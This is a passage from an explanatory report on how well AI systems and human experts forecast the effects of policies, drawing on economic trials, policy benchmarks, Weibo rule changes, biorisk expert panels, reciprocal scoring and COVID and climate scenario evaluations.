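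Model rankings in the simulations partly match rankings on real events. A model's combined score in the simulations correlated at 0.90 with its place on one leaderboard for real events and 0.86 on another, but only 0.37 on a third. After adjusting for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero. Stronger models may simply be better at everything, in which case the simulations add little to an ordinary capability test. None of these comparisons included forecasts of a policy's effects.

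These worlds differ most from a legislature in how people respond. In the disease test, the researchers set the vaccinated share of the population to half. Nobody refuses the vaccine, travels to avoid it or meets more friends because they feel protected. This is a hard intervention, whereas passing a compute cap is a soft one that developers may try to get around. Freeciv has rivals who fight and make treaties, but fixed programs control them. They can't lobby to change the rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting such opponents may not transfer to adaptive, human-like ones.

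Nobody inside the simulation reads the forecasts, so a forecast cannot change the outcome it is scored against. This makes scoring simpler, but it leaves out laboratories that rush their training runs after a forecast makes a cap look likely. An examiner could include such reactions by letting simulated laboratories see the Predictor's answer before they act, and then checking whether the answer was still right.

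### Simulators of AI regulation

A simulator for a compute cap would need developers with different resources and motives, inspectors who can make mistakes, competing governments, and ways to evade the law. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a simulator of this kind, whose outcomes would include "compliance theatre", where firms only appear to comply, and regulatory arbitrage, where they exploit differences between rules. It also proposes calibrating the simulated actors to real data, which is the hardest part because there is little data on how AI developers respond to binding limits.

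Several smaller simulators already exist, and some include the strategic behaviour missing from ForecastBench-Sim. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error how close they can get to a legal limit. When the regulator updated its rules in the ordinary way, harm to consumers fell only from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale, and the firms did not reliably stop testing the limit. Enforcement designed to counter gaming reduced harm by 0.025 compared with fixed machine-readable rules, at no extra cost. The paper presents these as synthetic results about a mechanism, not estimates for any real industry.

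*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two rival countries, in which either can advance in secret and monitoring is costly. As computing power grows during the pause, a cheater needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Getting these figures right would show that a Predictor could solve the game, but how long a real pause would last depends on whether the game's assumptions are true.

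Other researchers have used language models to simulate people. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models played regulators, developers and users. When users based their trust on how well the regulator did its job, developers and regulators tended to behave worse. The results did not always match game theory, and the mismatch is hard to interpret. The models may have captured something about people that the theory leaves out, or they may just simulate people badly.

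Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, checked this approach against records. Their system, PolicyCast, draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models use evidence dated before each decision to predict whether a policy will pass, whom it will affect and who will gain or lose. On 153 policies from 2024 onwards, asking one model about all the affected groups at once scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than giving each group its own simulated agent. This was true for all three models tested. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02.

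The conversations between agents may also be a misleading picture of lobbying. The researchers replayed 121 cases in which one agent had accepted another's proposal. Without the proposal, the agent took the suggested action 5.8 percent of the time. A full persuasive pitch raised this to 35.5 percent, but simply listing the action as an option raised it to 40.5 percent, so the arguments themselves seem to have added nothing.

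PolicyCast is the closest of these systems to a tested simulator of AI policy, but its scores measure agreement with experts rather than the effects of policies. For the comparison of 153 policies, another language model extracted the "correct" gains and losses from expert commentary. Predicting whether a bill will pass is a different skill from predicting its effects, such as whether a licence would reduce accidents. In predicting passage, a rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress beat a model that used the bill's text.

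*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses simulation for a more modest purpose: to identify which actors and hidden information a policy's effects depend on, so that researchers know what to study in the real world. It models the companies, testers and regulators involved in evaluating AI, and can include rules that force companies to disclose private test results. A legislator could use such a simulator to find weak points in a bill without trusting any of the numbers the simulator produces.

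Several simulators that disagree would help in testing a Predictor. Lee and colleagues suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can infer them. An examiner could do the same with a compute cap by building one world for each of the three rival causal models in the earlier example. The Predictor would see only records from before the cap and would have to forecast the risk with and without it. If the records pointed to one of the three models, a good Predictor should get the effect roughly right. If they fitted all three equally well, it should report that it doesn't know which way the cap would change the risk. A Predictor that passed in every world could still miss a response to the law that no programmer had thought to include.

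## Tests against randomised trials and past policies

Real events include responses that no programmer had to think of, and AI systems have become very good at forecasting ordinary events. Metaculus is a website where people and automated forecasters (bots) compete to give the most accurate probabilities. In September 2026, an AI won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Shortly before the Cup ended, when bots held five of the top ten places, de Neufville withdrew an earlier verdict that language models could not compete with the best people (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings are public.

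*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily produce (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Anyone using bots would also have to choose them carefully, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

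ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, has produced similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Always answering 50 percent would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are now answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

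Forecasts of AI progress have been an exception to this good record. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, that year. AI had solved one by November. A forecast of the effects of AI regulation depends on a forecast of AI progress, so it would have the same weakness.

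### Why this is not yet skill at effects

A forecaster can predict next quarter's electric car sales quite well from last quarter's sales and the news, without knowing how many of those sales depend on a subsidy.

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, they seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to thought that current systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. A new test is due in a few months. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts.

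At least one company also tries to build causal forecasts out of conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background facts, such as whether the economy was already weak, have 1,024 possible combinations. No human team would forecast an outcome for each combination with and without a policy, but an AI can do so easily. Averaging the results with the same weights for both options is the back-door adjustment described earlier, so it fails if the list omits an important confounder. Nobody has yet studied how well this method works in practice.

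### Forecasting the results of trials

A randomised trial avoids confounding because it assigns the treatment at random. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used such trials to test forecasts of how interventions affect real people.

Economists often register a trial before they have its results, describing whom they will treat and what they will measure. Vivalt looked for registered studies whose results first became public in 2026. One AI model wrote forecasting questions from the registrations and a second reviewed them, without seeing the results. Six models then forecast the effects without web access. Of 14,103 candidate questions, 1,459 from 36 papers had a published result that matched the question well enough. The studies cover subjects such as help for job seekers, AI tutoring, HIV medication and discrimination by nursing homes.

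The forecasts and results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, one SD is 50 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, had a median error of 0.053 SD, or 2.7 percentage points for such an outcome. Its average error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098 SD, because some of its forecasts were far off.

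The table gives mean squared errors for the 21 papers released since May, the only ones recent enough to test Astra on. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the published estimate slightly, because every trial has sampling noise. The last column subtracts that noise, using the 19 papers that made this possible:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|
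| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1, the oldest model tested | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Predicting zero effect is harder to beat than it sounds, because many well-meant programmes change very little. Astra's error was 47 percent lower than that of predicting zero with papers weighted equally, and 36 percent lower with questions weighted equally.

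Vivalt also compared the models with the average of earlier trials of the same programme, which a careful official might use as a forecast. In an older collection covering 47 pairs of programme and outcome, the average of the other trials predicted the remaining one with a mean squared error of 0.035, after rescaling the effects to the size of the recent ones. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the two sets of trials differ and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Even several trials of the same programme can be a poor guide to the next one. The study did not test whether Astra would beat human experts, because none forecast the 2026 trials.

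#### How well the models judged their own uncertainty

Each model also gave a range that should contain the published result 80 percent of the time. The ranges did so 75 to 83 percent of the time for five of the six models, and 65 percent of the time for GPT-5.1. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

This is much better than the same kind of forecast in the simulated worlds, where models regularly put their upper estimates too low. It is also useful, because a legislator who sees a wider range for one programme than for another has some reason to pay for a trial of the first.

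Forecast errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer descriptions. The extra detail may help the models, but researchers may also write more about the kinds of study that are easier to forecast.

#### Simulated participants

Vivalt's models estimated each effect directly. Another approach is to have a model answer as if it were a participant, once with the treatment and once without, and compare the answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whom Vivalt cites, did this in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). They studied mainly survey experiments in psychology and political science, along with some megastudies, which test many treatments at once.

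This approach suits questions such as whether a message about AI risk makes voters more favourable to a compute cap. It is harder to see how the approach would predict the cap's effect on risk, because a person's answer to a survey a few minutes after reading a message is very different from a company's decision about where to build its next data centre.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

Anyone who tests a forecaster on past events has to guard against leakage, which means the forecaster has already seen the answer. The simplest protection is to collect forecasts before the event. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, did this for all 104 matches of the tournament.

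Because trials take years, Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended. But economists talk about their results before they publish them. Vivalt found early results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a programme report, and excluded every paper whose results might have been disclosed earlier.

The models were also asked whether they recalled any results. They reported none from the papers that passed the screening, but did report some from papers that Vivalt had excluded. So the check can catch leaks, although a model could still have absorbed a result without being able to recall its source.

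If leakage explained the good scores, it would show up in the papers that the models forecast best. Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers. Perhaps the best evidence against leakage comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its training data end in August 2025, yet its mean squared error on papers released since May 2026 was 0.023, almost as good as Astra's.

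Some registrations gave useful hints by including pilot findings. The plan for the nursing-home study, for example, reported racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in a pilot. Papers whose plans contained pilot findings supplied 611 of the 862 questions released since May, so the newest sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Without these papers and two other groups of doubtful papers, Astra's error was 0.025, compared with 0.049 for always predicting zero, which is about the same relative advantage as before.

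The Predictor could be tested in the same way. LawZero would set a cutoff date for the Predictor's dataset, and outsiders would collect the trials that reported results after that date. A legislature could then use the scores to decide how far to trust the Predictor.

### Past policies the models had read about

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested models on real policies instead of trials. The benchmark has 40 cases from 11 countries, on policies such as minimum wages, gun laws and health insurance. For each case, at least one peer-reviewed study had measured the policy's effect with a credible method. The models were usually asked what would have happened to an outcome such as crime or employment if the government had not adopted the policy. Four models answered each case ten times under each of five wordings, giving 8,000 answers.

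The models were right 79.6 percent of the time. Individual models ranged from 67.6 percent for GPT-4.1 to 96.3 percent for GPT-5.2. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored between 63 and 65 percent.

The overall figure makes the model look better than it is, because it combines two formats. In 14 cases, the model answered yes or no to a claim about the policy and was right 98.7 percent of the time. But the correct answer was no in all 14, so a model that always answered no would have had a perfect score. In the other 26 cases, the model chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and was right 69.3 percent of the time. "No significant change" was never correct, so picking increase or decrease at random would have scored 50 percent on average. GPT-4.1 scored 51.7 percent.

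The wording of the question mattered even more than the choice of model:

| Wording | Correct, three-way format |
|---|---|
| Template asking for causal channels and confounders | 94.0% |
| Request to think step by step | 93.1% |
| Plain question | 72.0% |
| Model told that it is an experienced econometrician | 53.3% |
| Model told that "some analysts" see no effect | 34.2% |

The analysts in the last row were fictitious, and the prompt gave no evidence for their view beyond a general mention of other possible causes. The prompt still cut accuracy by more than half. Across both formats the fall was smaller, from 80.8 to 57.1 percent, because in the yes-or-no cases a claim of no effect happened to favour the right answer. The prompt also asked whether the model agreed with the analysts, so this leading question may have caused some of the drop.

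Taking the majority of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. One of the hardest cases was a well-known study of Israeli daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late. The models got it right only 39 percent of the time. Yanjie He attributes such errors to intuition overriding knowledge, but the evidence for this is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on counter-intuitive cases, yet average accuracy in the three-way format was about the same for obvious results (68 percent) and counter-intuitive ones (69 percent).

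#### Recall and forecasting

Yanjie He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so the models could have answered correctly from memory, and their answers are not forecasts in the usual sense. The models did no better on more heavily cited studies, which He takes as evidence against simple recall. This evidence is weak because all 40 studies are prominent.

The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. GPT-5.2's 96.3 percent is weak evidence of how well the model would forecast the effects of a law that nobody has studied. But if a remark about unnamed analysts leads an older model to give the wrong answer when the right one was probably in its training data, its forecasts about an untested law deserve even less trust.

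Contextualization is meant to prevent this kind of error, since the Scientist AI would treat the remark only as somebody's claim. But if the legislator's staff put "the policy had no effect" into the context as a fact, the Predictor would have to reason as if it were true.

An examiner could test this without waiting for any outcome by asking the predictor twice for the risk under a compute cap, once with the sentence about the analysts and once without it. If the answers differed by several percentage points, a lobbyist could change the forecast just by getting a sentence into the staff's briefing.

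### Rule changes on a social network

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, came closer to a test of regulation. They studied Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can attach corrections to misleading posts. Between 2023 and 2025, Weibo made five documented changes to this service, such as letting more people write corrections and later paying 5 to 50 yuan for each approved one.

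For each change, forecasters had to say whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same, both in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90. That makes 40 questions. The forecasters saw the text of the new rule and up to 90 days of earlier data. A statistical model projected what would have happened without the change, and anything within 20 percent of the projection counted as stable. The results were:

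| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 51.7% |
| Average of 12 people familiar with the service | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

Always answering "increase" would have scored 40 percent, since that was the correct answer to 16 of the 40 questions. Astra's lead over the human forecasters is promising but uncertain. Its score would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if the 40 questions were unrelated, and the margin is probably wider because they come from only five events.

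It is also unclear whether the rule changes caused the changes in activity. No comparable network kept the old rules, so the correct answers depend on the projection. The third event mainly updated the published description of the rules, and the researchers could not confirm when any change took effect. Two of the four measures still fell in both periods. The second event came six weeks after the first, in the middle of the longer period for judging the first event's results. Fan and colleagues say they are not measuring causal effects. Their questions are closer to conditional forecasts, in which a model can get credit for predicting a decline that would have happened anyway.

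Leakage is possible here too. All five changes came before April 2026, when Astra's training data ends, so Astra may have read about the results of the payments. The human forecasters knew the service well and may have remembered those results.

The models were much worse at forecasting day-to-day activity. Here they helped set the parameters of a simulation of the network, which produced the daily forecasts. The average correlation with actual activity was between −0.10 and 0.16, depending on the model and the measure. An agency can choose between two rules if it knows the direction of their effects, but it also needs the timing to decide how many inspectors to hire.

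### The distance to AI regulation

Vivalt's study provides the best evidence so far that AI can forecast effects and not only events. In the earlier example with the alarming incident, the compute cap lowered the risk of catastrophe from 8.8 to 5.3 percent. One standard deviation is about 28 percentage points for an outcome with a probability of 8.8 percent, so Astra's median error would be 1.5 points if the study's error rates applied here. A forecaster with errors of that size would usually recognise that the cap helps, but might put the benefit at 2 or 5 points instead of 3.5. It would be no use in the other example, where the cap lowered the risk by only 0.3 points.

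But there is little reason to expect the error rates to carry over to forecasts about AI regulation. They come from trials that economists chose to run, could measure and had described in detail. Many of these trials resemble earlier published ones, such as trials of tutoring or job-search advice. The forecast ranges contained 80 percent of the results for this group of trials. A worldwide pause on AI development is outside that group, so this record would not support a narrow range around a forecast of the pause's effects.

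Trials also treat too few people to change the conditions around them, while a law can change those conditions for everybody. Suppose a regulator randomly chose 20 developers of AI agents, required them to pass a safety inspection, and found that their sales fell by 10 percent because customers switched to uninspected rivals. If a law required every developer in the country to pass the inspection, customers would have no uninspected rival at home, so sales might hardly fall, or customers might move to foreign suppliers. A model that forecast the trial's result perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the law's effects. According to the Lucas critique, developers would also revise their plans once the rule applied to all of them.

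Vivalt's sample includes two studies of larger-scale policies, one on phone bans in American schools and one on limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid. Both compare changes in places that adopted the policy with changes in places that did not, rather than assigning the policy at random. Together with a third study, they supply only 53 of the 1,459 questions, too few to show whether the models forecast policies as well as they forecast trials. The most useful next test would be a larger set of such studies, with forecasts made before the results came out, because studies of state AI laws could eventually be added to it.

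Even that test would cover only measurable outcomes. Researchers can check forecasts against test scores from schools that banned phones and daily activity on Weibo, but not against the catastrophe that a compute cap is meant to prevent, because it has never happened.

Some parts of an AI law do resemble the trials. Vivalt's models did fairly well on questions like whether a reminder letter leads more developers to report incidents, or whether a shorter form speeds up licence applications. A legislator could reasonably use a current model to help draft those clauses. But its success with letters and forms would be very weak evidence that it could help choose between a cap, a licence and a pause.

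## The record of human experts and scenario modellers

A legislator choosing between a cap, a licence and a pause can already consult human forecasters, and an AI predictor would have to do better than they do. Several panels of experts have forecast what AI safeguards or AI policies would achieve. Epidemic and climate modellers have been forecasting under stated conditions for longer, and enough time has passed to compare some of their projections with what happened.

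### Experts on AI and epidemics

The largest study of how language models might help people make biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025, the Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The panel then answered again on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities, with and without safeguards. These are some of the experts' medians:

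| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the law requires firms that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the new ability adds.

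These are conditional forecasts, as worded in the Institute's memo. The last two rows assume the same AI ability, which controls for one confounder, because an alarming ability could both raise the risk and prompt new laws. Other confounders remain. For example, an expert might expect governments to require screening mainly after a near miss, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are. She might also think that a government competent enough to require screening will be good at containing outbreaks, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

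The gap of 0.85 percentage points between the last two rows may not be the reduction in risk that a typical expert expects from the safeguards. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.5, 1.25 and 5 percent, and the risk with them at 0.4, 0.3 and 4.9 percent. The medians are 1.25 and 0.4, as in the study, yet two of the three experts think the safeguards cut the risk by only 0.1 points. A legislator should ask each expert for the difference between the two risks and take the median of the answers.

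The panel was badly wrong about timing. The 1.5 percent figure assumed that AI had matched the top virologists, which most members did not expect until after 2030. But the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists some months after the o3 result. The respondents' median risk for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, well below the 1.5 percent that the earlier forecast implied, even though the new survey's definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different make-ups. But people asked to imagine a model passing a test may imagine the rest of the world changing more than it actually does,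 and forecasts that assume a new law could have the same flaw.

The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of the table below concerns the group that had only the internet, and the other half the group that also had language models from the summer of 2025:

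| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual figures are about five people against four, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit but is very unlikely to have missed one of 15 points. A forecast that the models would make no difference would have been much closer to the result than the panel's medians. Vivalt's tests of AI systems also used zero effect as one of their baselines, and Astra beat it.

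The panelists who forecast the trial best still disagreed about epidemics almost as much as the full panel did. The middle half of the full panel's forecasts for a 2028 outbreak ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the middle half ran from 0.01 to 0.725 percent. Checking who does well on near-term questions may still be a good way to choose forecasters.

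Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters' estimates of the risk given various results of a future trial also fell into a much narrower range than before. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, though some of it could be conformity.

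### Panels on AI policies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate how each of six US AI policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force. These forecasts were interventional, because the instructions told respondents to ignore the conditions, political or otherwise, under which a policy might pass.

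One of the six was a compute tax, which would charge those who use large amounts of electricity for AI $50 per megawatt-hour and give the revenue to consumers. The median economist expected it to have no effect on either measure in 2030, with or without rapid AI progress. Still, 45.9 percent of economists opposed the tax, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The median economist also forecast no effect from more generous unemployment insurance, which 62.3 percent supported. The economists evidently cared about more than growth and employment, and the survey had no question about how the tax would affect the risk of a catastrophe.

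The study also found that economists' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. If the same is true of AI risk, better forecasts of AI progress would leave much of the argument over a compute cap unresolved. The sample is a reason for caution, though, because the researchers invited 4,866 experts to a survey that took about eight hours and got usable answers from 121.

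The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it has asked experts about catastrophes under different rates of AI progress, but not under different policies. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 5 percent if it was rapid.

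The four-point gap is not an estimate of the benefit of a compute cap, even though a cap would probably slow AI down. Progress could be slow because research turned out to be hard, and that world would differ from one in which governments held back developers who knew how to go further. The 5 percent also already allows for some regulation, since the same experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

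### Scoring forecasters against one another

Most of these answers will never meet an outcome that could prove them right or wrong. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward accuracy anyway. It works like this:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the outcome with no new policy, and then with the policy in force immediately and all else equal.
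3. The organiser pays each forecaster according to how close her answers are to the other team's medians.
4. The difference between the two forecasts is the estimated effect of the policy.

If a forecaster believes that the other team is competent and trying to be accurate, her best guess at that team's median forecast is her own estimate of the right answer.

In the paper's model, each forecaster also cares somewhat about being right for its own sake. She loses α(f − θ)² if her forecast f misses the truth θ, and π(f − m)² if it misses the others' average m. Her best forecast is then

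f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster cares three times as much about a prize for matching the other forecasters as about the truth. If she thinks the risk under a cap is 5 percent but expects the others to say 9, she will say 8. But if the others also think it is 5 percent and reason as she does, they will say 8 too, so she should say 7.25. Repeating this reasoning brings everyone back to 5. If nobody cared about the truth, they could all say 9 and collect the full prize.

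Karger and colleagues give a similar example about laziness. Three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win if their answers agree. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, they have to do it too.

Another weakness is that a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other team doesn't know. The paper's remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. Large teams would not help with secrets, because an employee who knew about an unreported accident at an AI company would still score better by forecasting as if it had never happened.

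The main objection to the method is that it rewards agreement rather than truth. Karger and colleagues first tested it on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. When the researchers scored people's whole ranges instead of their central forecasts, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

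So the incentive gets people to try. But these forecasts were about ordinary events a few weeks away, and careful people tend to converge on roughly the right answer about such events. They may not converge on it when forecasting the effect of an untried policy.

The second test came closer to that problem. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 measures against Covid-19 would save. The teams ranked the measures in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the best package, which combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to prevent just over 40,000 deaths in 2020.

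Despite this agreement, their combined median for US deaths in 2020 was too low, at 280,000 when the actual number was just under 379,000. The error of about 99,000 is more than twice the expected benefit of the best package. A constant error would cancel out in the subtraction, but if a mask mandate prevents a certain share of future deaths, people who underestimate the epidemic will also underestimate how many deaths the mandate prevents.

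Later research supports parts of the ranking. A European study, for example, also found that banning large gatherings did relatively little. Several studies found only weak support for the stay-at-home order, the forecasters' favourite single measure, though Karger and colleagues point out that many real orders were looser than the one they had asked about. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact beliefs.

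An examiner could score the Predictor by how far its forecasts are from such a panel's median, but this would penalise it wherever its forecasts were more accurate than the panel's. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) extends reciprocal scoring to existential risks and to measures for reducing them. This problem is more serious there, because later studies would be much less likely to expose a mistake that everyone shared.

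Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* because of an error involving a survey question it had framed as a prediction of this kind.

IARPA, the agency that proposed scoring forecasts on replayed games, wanted to check counterfactuals against the truth. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that analysts constantly rely on claims about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, for example when they draw lessons from a failure, but that little research had examined how often such claims are correct. According to a later IARPA summary, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations for FOCUS. The pandemic study recruited people who had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises, including FOCUS, so some of them may have had a tested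 record on counterfactuals, though only in simulated worlds.

### Telling a wrong model from a wrong assumption

A forecast made under stated conditions can fail because the conditions never came about or because the forecaster misjudged their effects. Suppose a modeller projects 10,000 hospital admissions a week if 70 percent of people get a vaccine and 6,000 if 80 percent do. If 79 percent get it and there are 6,300 admissions a week, the first projection is far off only because it assumed that 70 percent would be vaccinated.

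The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began making projections of this kind in early 2021. In each round, between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for up to a year ahead, usually under four scenarios that combined two levels of one factor with two levels of another. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the projections from 14 rounds with what happened.

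They first excluded all weeks after a variant that the scenarios did not include became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to reality, which left 31 percent of all scenario-week combinations. Selecting by assumptions mattered because picking the projections closest to actual deaths would have made any model look good.

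Even on this favourable selection, the teams were overconfident. A typical model's 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual number of deaths only 42 percent of the time. Combining the models raised this to 78 percent. The Hub averaged the teams' probabilities after removing the highest and lowest values, so disagreement between teams made the combined range wider. The Scientist AI is supposed to average over rival causal models in a similar way, so the Hub's improvement is modest evidence for that part of the design.

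However, an unexpected variant made the scenarios obsolete in half of the Hub's 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The researchers cancelled the release of another round when Omicron appeared. In later rounds, the modellers responded by including scenarios in which a new variant escaped immunity. A legislator would want a forecast of a compute cap's effects to stay valid for years, so a forecaster of AI policy could similarly include scenarios with an unexpected jump in what AI can do.

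Three rounds also varied the restrictions on public life, which are the closest thing in the exercise to a compute cap. Howerton and colleagues could not check the assumptions about restrictions against data, as they did for vaccination. Even a perfect check would have covered only the scenario closest to what happened, so the effect of the restrictions would still have been untested.

#### Correcting climate projections for actual emissions

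Climate scientists can sometimes rescue a projection whose assumption was wrong. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, re-scored 17 projections, the earliest from 1970. Each one depended on a guess about future emissions, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. The researchers therefore compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. They calculated

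3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming that a doubling would produce if forcing rose gradually.

For example, suppose a model projected that forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre in a decade and temperature by 0.3°C, but forcing actually rose by 0.4 and temperature by 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50 percent too high, but the formula gives 1.85°C for both the model and the real world, so the physics was right and the error came from the guess about emissions.

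Correcting for actual forcing raised the number of projections consistent with the temperature record from 10 to 14 of the 17. A well-known 1988 model by James Hansen and co-workers projected too much warming in two of its three scenarios, but both were consistent with the record after this correction.

The method can also be used to identify projections that were right by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. RealClimate (2019) rates a 1972 projection by Sawyer as the most accurate of the early ones in both warming and forcing, but calls this accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

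Hansen's third scenario assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000, and it failed both tests. Hausfather and colleagues attribute the second failure to the correction method, because the simple ratio is unreliable when the assumed path is too different from the real one. Adjusting a forecast that assumed unrestricted AI development to fit a world with a development pause would be similarly risky.

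### Whether AI has an equivalent of emissions

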